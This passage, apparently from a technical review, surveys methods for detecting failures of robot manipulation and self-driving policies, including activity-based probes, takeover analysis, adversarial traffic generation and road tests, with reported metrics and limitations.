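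ActProbe still depends on a suitable description of the task. Replacing the description of coffee-making tasks with one from an unrelated category lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.82 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

ActProbe also sped up reinforcement learning on one simulated task that involved moving a bottle of salad dressing. Training started from GR00T, a policy that had learned from demonstrations. The policy received a reward only at the end of a successful run, so a run that was clearly failing provided little useful information. ActProbe ended such runs early and started new ones. The policy reached the final success rate of ordinary training with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator.

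Some of this saving may not come from failure detection, because the faster training also started a new run immediately after each success, while ordinary training waited until a fixed time had passed. The researchers retrained the detector after every policy update because the policy's failures change as it learns.

The detectors did poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained them on simulated runs and then applied them to recordings of a humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton, with 12 runs for each object. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 runs correctly, SAFE five, and a single-sample version of Sentinel's consistency check one. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever worked better, would have been right on at least 12 runs. The thresholds came from a simulator with a different robot, so they may have been far too high or too low for the real one.

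### Combining signals without failure data

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined internal activity with changes of plan but used no failed runs. Their first score measures how far the activity f is from its average μ in the training data:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

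The second score compares overlapping plans, as ActProbe does. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a 1 cm change matters more when the robot is slowly inserting a part than when it is swinging its arm across a table. An alarm goes off if either score is too high.

The researchers tested two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. Here are some of the areas under the precision–recall curve:

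| Task and policy | Unfamiliar activity | Changing plans | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Combining the scores avoids the worst results, although one score alone is sometimes better. An engineer who knew that failures on the blocks task usually came with changes of plan would do better to use only the score that detects those changes. The two rows for cups are not directly comparable, because this area also depends on how often each policy failed.

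### Changed cameras and frequent warnings

A detector can learn to recognise the conditions in which failures happened during its training instead of the failures themselves. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested this by altering the camera images given to a vision-language-action model. The model attempted five simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each type of image. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%.

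Mahato and Ren then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. Its ROC-AUC within failed runs was 0.97 with the black rectangle and fell to 0.69 when they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the classifier. The classifier had therefore learned something more general than the presence of a black rectangle, but much of its accuracy did not carry over to the shifted images.

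Even these scores may be too high, because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. The classifier may partly be recognising how far a familiar run has progressed.

*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses changed conditions by training and calibrating SAFE with contrast sets that vary both the images and the instructions. On a real Franka arm, this version detected failures more reliably than the original, and varying both worked better than varying only one. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs also outperformed one trained on real runs, which take more effort to collect. This supports setting the threshold with at least some real runs, which Huang and colleagues did not do for their humanoid.

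A detector that ranks steps well may still give too many warnings. Mahato and Ren's best classifier raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run when the camera image was unaltered. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43% of ordinary runs. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs, so the average could be higher on new ones.

The choice of threshold partly explains the warnings. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores for individual steps, so a run with hundreds of steps has many chances to exceed it. The warnings covered only 2.6% of all steps, but they came in several short bursts per run. A threshold based on each successful run's peak score would interrupt far fewer good runs but miss more failures.

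## Evidence from real road vehicles

A failure state here is a situation in which the car is likely to crash, leave its route or get stuck unless someone intervenes. Researchers can let a robot arm fail and record what happened, but on a public road a safety driver takes control before the car hits anything, so the main evidence of a possible failure is the takeover. Researchers have used records of takeovers to retrain driving policies. They have also looked for failures with a second driving network and with staged traffic on test tracks. Some of the policies were trained by reinforcement learning, while others were trained by imitation or built with conventional engineering.

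### What a takeover reveals

A takeover shows that the driver didn't want the car to keep driving itself, but the car may not have been about to fail. Drivers also take over because the car has missed a turn, because they feel uneasy, or for no particular reason. If the car makes a mistake that the driver doesn't notice and that has no consequences, the recording looks like ordinary driving. A falling takeover rate can therefore mean that the car has improved or that its drivers have become less attentive.

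Public statistics have the same weakness. California publishes reports of "disengagements", which include takeovers and cases where the system itself gives up control. A disengagement doesn't necessarily prevent a crash, so disengagement rates can't be compared directly with crash rates. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the 2021 disengagement rate for the best self-driving cars at about 2 per 100,000 miles, compared with about 0.19 crashes for the average American driver. They take this as a sign that the cars are less safe than people, while noting that others have criticised the disengagement rate as biased. The cars alone would crash about as often as people do if one disengagement in ten prevented a crash, and about a tenth as often if only one in 100 did, not counting the failures that drivers missed.

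Drivers also tend to take over late. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 usable recordings of takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities for *Improving While Deployed*. About 36% of the takeovers in the original logs concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles. The driving model had learned by imitation, and copying the drivers' takeovers would teach it to react as late as they did.

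The researchers therefore made copies of each correction, shifted to start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variations of the model's own plans. A second network scored these candidates. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaced the recorded movement as the training target if it scored clearly higher.

The models were tested in 587 simulated scenes rebuilt from other real takeovers. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model trained to copy the drivers in 75.3%, and the model trained on the adjusted targets in 81.6%. The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so success rates on the road could be higher or lower.

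### Finding the cause of a takeover

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to identify the cause of each takeover before using it to retrain a reinforcement learning policy. They look for another road user who did something that the policy had rarely or never met in training:

1. Train a prediction network on the policy's training history. Given the last few moments, it generates possible future positions for each road user.
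2. Work backwards through the recording from the takeover. For each road user in each half-second frame, generate 1,000 possible positions one second ahead and estimate how probable the real position was.
3. If the probability is below 0.01%, count the behaviour as unfamiliar. The earliest unfamiliar moment is the start of the cause.
4. If nobody behaved in an unfamiliar way, classify the takeover as casual and discard it.
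5. Otherwise, rebuild the scene in a simulator and retrain the policy there.

In one case, the network predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. In some training runs, the simulated pedestrian speeds up as in the recording. In others, the pedestrian follows the recording only up to that moment and then reacts to the car as ordinary traffic would. This variety is meant to stop the policy from memorising one recording or braking for everyone.

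The researchers analysed 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. In the CARLA simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking vehicle cutting in. They trained on about five cases of each type and tested on all of them. Some tests used a milder version of the behaviour, to check that the car hadn't become too cautious.

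The table compares the method against training on exact replays and against a version that picked the start of the cause at random. "Stuck" runs neither passed nor ended in a collision.

| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replays | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Random start | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
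| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

DRARL nearly eliminated collisions, but the car got stuck in 18% and 13% of cases, which never happened after training on replays. Some of the added safety therefore came from excessive caution. In a further test that started the rebuilt scenes at the moment of takeover, retraining made almost no difference because the policy had already made its mistake by then.

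The evidence that DRARL can recognise casual takeovers is weaker, because the researchers didn't test it on any real ones. Instead, they treated each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as a casual takeover. The method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them, or 99.7% when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. They also simulated takeovers caused by litter that the car's perception system had missed, and the method correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7% of 600 frames.

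These rates are for single frames. If errors were independent, the method would find a false cause in about 79% of ten-second recordings at an error rate of 7.5% per frame, and in about 6% at a rate of 0.3%.

DRARL's definition of a cause is a bigger limitation. A policy can misjudge a gap in traffic, as some of the simulated cars at intersections did, even when everyone else is behaving normally. DRARL would discard the resulting takeover as casual. It also can't find failures that drivers missed.

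Zhou and colleagues had trained the policy used in these tests in CARLA, on the same map as the tests. It was not the robotaxis' software, and the retrained version never drove a real car. The takeovers show which situations were difficult for the robotaxis, but this policy might have failed in different ones.

### Mining a policy's own mistakes

A simulator can supply mistakes without a driver having to catch them. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, present R²LPL, a method that runs a driving policy in simulation and collects three kinds of state:

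- the four seconds before a collision or before the car leaves the road
- moments when a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, and the second before them
- states where the policy waits or moves off very differently from the human driver in the original recording.

For each of these states, the method searches a library of 4,096 possible paths for one that is safe and makes progress. If it finds none, it discards the state as unrecoverable. Otherwise, the best paths become training targets. The policy retrains on these and on a selection of earlier corrections, then drives again and makes new mistakes.

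The policy had learned by imitation. The researchers tested it only in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded road driving, and not on a vehicle. On 272 difficult scenarios, five rounds raised its score from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100, compared with 86.0 for the recorded human driving. In the first round, the score for avoiding collisions rose by 16 points but the score for progress fell by 20, so the car had again become too cautious. Later rounds recovered most of that 20-point loss.

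Discarding unrecoverable states was important. A version that used the human recordings as targets, without checking whether the car could still follow them, never scored above 67.3 and later got worse. The full method's score also rose, from 65.3 to 78.4, when the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of following their recordings. But in both tests the policy practised on the same 272 scenarios that the researchers used to score it, so the gains show that the method can repair known failures, and the repaired policy might do less well on new roads.

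### Two driving systems that disagree

Disagreement between two systems can mark a difficult moment even if the driver does nothing. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) treated Tesla's first-generation Autopilot as a black box and compared its steering with that of a separate neural network. The network was trained on recordings, using supervised learning, to predict the steering angle from camera images. The paper doesn't describe either system as a reinforcement learning policy.

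The data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving by 16 Teslas, with 6,500 disengagements. The researchers limited both steering angles to 10° either way, divided them by 10, and added up the differences between them over 30 frames (one second) of video. A total above 10, or an average difference of about 3.3° per frame, counted as disagreement.

They then tested whether disagreement could identify the window from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it. At the best threshold, the average of the false alarm rate and the share of missed windows was 9.6%, which they report as 90.4% accuracy. The abstract presents 90.4% as the share of difficult disengagements that the system predicted, which the body of the paper does not support.

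The test sampled equally from periods with and without disengagements, although periods with disengagements are much rarer on the road. The 6,500 six-second periods add up to about 11 of the 420 hours. If both error rates were 9.6%, the system would flag almost six minutes of every hour without a disengagement, and only about a fifth of the flagged time would belong to a disengagement. Some correct detections may also have come too late to help, because the last second of each period was after the disengagement.

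The second network learned from Autopilot's steering. If Autopilot consistently made a mistake, the network would learn to copy it, and the two would agree. In a separate test on photographs, Fridman and colleagues compared two image classifiers. Disagreement between them flagged 58% of the main classifier's errors, and in the other 42% both gave the same wrong answer.

The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, with a dashboard camera and a screen that warned the driver of disagreement. The delay from camera image to display was less than 0.2 seconds. The system appeared to work reliably during an evening rush hour and warned of several difficult situations. This test shows that the method can run in a moving car, but the researchers did not count missed failures or false alarms.

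### Provoking rare crashes on a test track

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles around the car being tested. These vehicles learned when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, so that a tester could estimate the car's crash rate from far fewer runs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the vehicles only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Almost every moment of traffic is harmless whatever the nearby vehicles do. If a vehicle is equally likely to make either of two moves, and the risk of a crash is the same after both, there is nothing to learn from which move preceded a crash. Training still nudges the network towards that move, but over many runs the nudges cancel out and only add noise.

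The researchers' method, dense deep reinforcement learning, removes steps in uncritical states, where the expected reward is the same for every available action. In practice, it decides which states to keep using a rough upper estimate of the crash risk over the next second or so. It then joins the remaining steps together, so that training credits the result of a run to the decisions that influenced it. The researchers proved that this leaves the average training update unchanged and doesn't increase its variance. In the simpler task, the method removed 99.3% of all steps, and the vehicles then learned to cause crashes.

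To estimate the true crash rate, they used importance sampling, as in the racing and humanoid tests, but applied it to every decision in a run. The weight of a crash is the product, over all steps, of

probability of the move in real traffic / probability of the move in the test.

For example, if real drivers make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and it happens half the time in the test, a crash after that cut-in counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 crashes. The estimate is unbiased as long as the test can produce every crash possible in the traffic model. The network controls only how often the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes its risky move, and everything else follows the model of normal driving.

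The network's reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because large weights make the estimate less precise. The network could therefore increase its reward by avoiding these crashes altogether, and when it trained on traffic that it controlled, the tests underestimated the crash rate. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the risky move 1% of the time.

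On a simulated two-lane motorway, the new method needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulating ordinary traffic took 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The two estimates agreed, but the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed a bias of 20%.

The track tests used a real Lincoln MKZ on a 4 km motorway loop and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual, as were the obstacles in HG-DAgger's road test, which also used a real car. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 runs on the motorway and 117 on the urban track, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. The claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster is based on this comparison.

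The track tests used a simplified traffic model to keep the number of runs manageable, so the estimated crash rates don't apply to real Michigan traffic. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests didn't cover failures to detect them. The car ran Autoware, open-source driving software with a conventional planner, so the experiments didn't test a reinforcement learning policy, although the method could be used for that.

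### Using the learned policy only when confident

*Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined a learned policy with a rule-based planner, as in the simulated T-junction tests. The learned policy acts only if the planner seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. Zhou and colleagues say the method uses the central limit theorem to estimate a distribution for the true value of each action. Confidence is low if the learned action's value is below the planner's.

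The choice therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the average return. Suppose the learned action has an average return of 0.8 and the planner's action 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. After ten tries of each, the probability that the learned action is really better is about 67%. After 100 tries of each, it is about 92%. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the car would follow the planner after ten tries and the learned policy after 100.

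Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, developed this into DCARL, which keeps learning from data collected while driving. They report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Like the T-junction system, it can fail if its value estimates are wrong. According to Tsinghua University, the team leader, Yang Diange, said afterwards that large-scale checks on open roads were still to come.

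### Road and track tests in 2026

The clearest road test of a policy trained with reinforcement learning took place in November 2026. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of ReCogDrive, a published driving model, on a full-size electric van. One version had learned by imitation, and the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning, using its score in the NAVSIM simulator as the reward.

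The two versions drove the same route one after the other in random order, and neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which version was driving. This reduces a major problem with takeovers, because the safety driver couldn't wait longer before taking over from the supposedly better version. The score was the share of the route completed before the first intervention, timeout or stall.

None of the 12 drives reached the end of the main route, which was 144 metres long with a left curve. The driver stopped every drive in the first half of the curve, where both versions steered towards the inner kerb. The reinforcement learning version went further in all six pairs, by an average of 10.4 metres. If the versions were equally good, a version chosen in advance would go further in all six pairs about 1.6% of the time. On a straight route, both versions completed all their drives.

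In the simulator, the two versions scored 0.861 and 0.904 out of 1. These scores correctly predicted which version would go further, but couldn't predict that both would fail on the same gentle curve at no more than 4 m/s. Neither version had trained on data from the van, which probably contributed to the failures.

In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), researchers also tested a policy on a full-size autonomous truck on a snow-covered track. The policy had learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data instead of trial and error. The truck followed other vehicles, handled being overtaken by one, and drove around curves. The researchers present this as qualitative evidence and give no failure rate.

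### Real cars, recordings and simulators

None of these studies relied on a simulator alone for all its evidence, but three of them tested their retrained policies only in simulation:

| Work | Real vehicle | Recorded road data | Simulator | Reinforcement learning policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | Warning system on the road | 420 hours of Autopilot driving | No | No |
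| Feng and colleagues | Car on two tracks with virtual traffic | Used to model normal traffic | Yes | No, only the traffic |
| Cao and colleagues (DCARL) | Experimental vehicle | Collected while driving | Yes | Yes, with a default policy |
| Huang and colleagues | Van, 20 drives on three routes | In NAVSIM | Yes | Yes |
| *Beyond Policy Support* | Truck on a snowy track | Used for training | Yes | Yes |
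| Zhou and colleagues (DRARL) | No | 2,843 disengagements | All policy tests | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Source of the takeovers only | 11,162 takeovers | All tests of the retrained model | No |
| Gong and colleagues (R²LPL) | No | In nuPlan | All policy tests | No |
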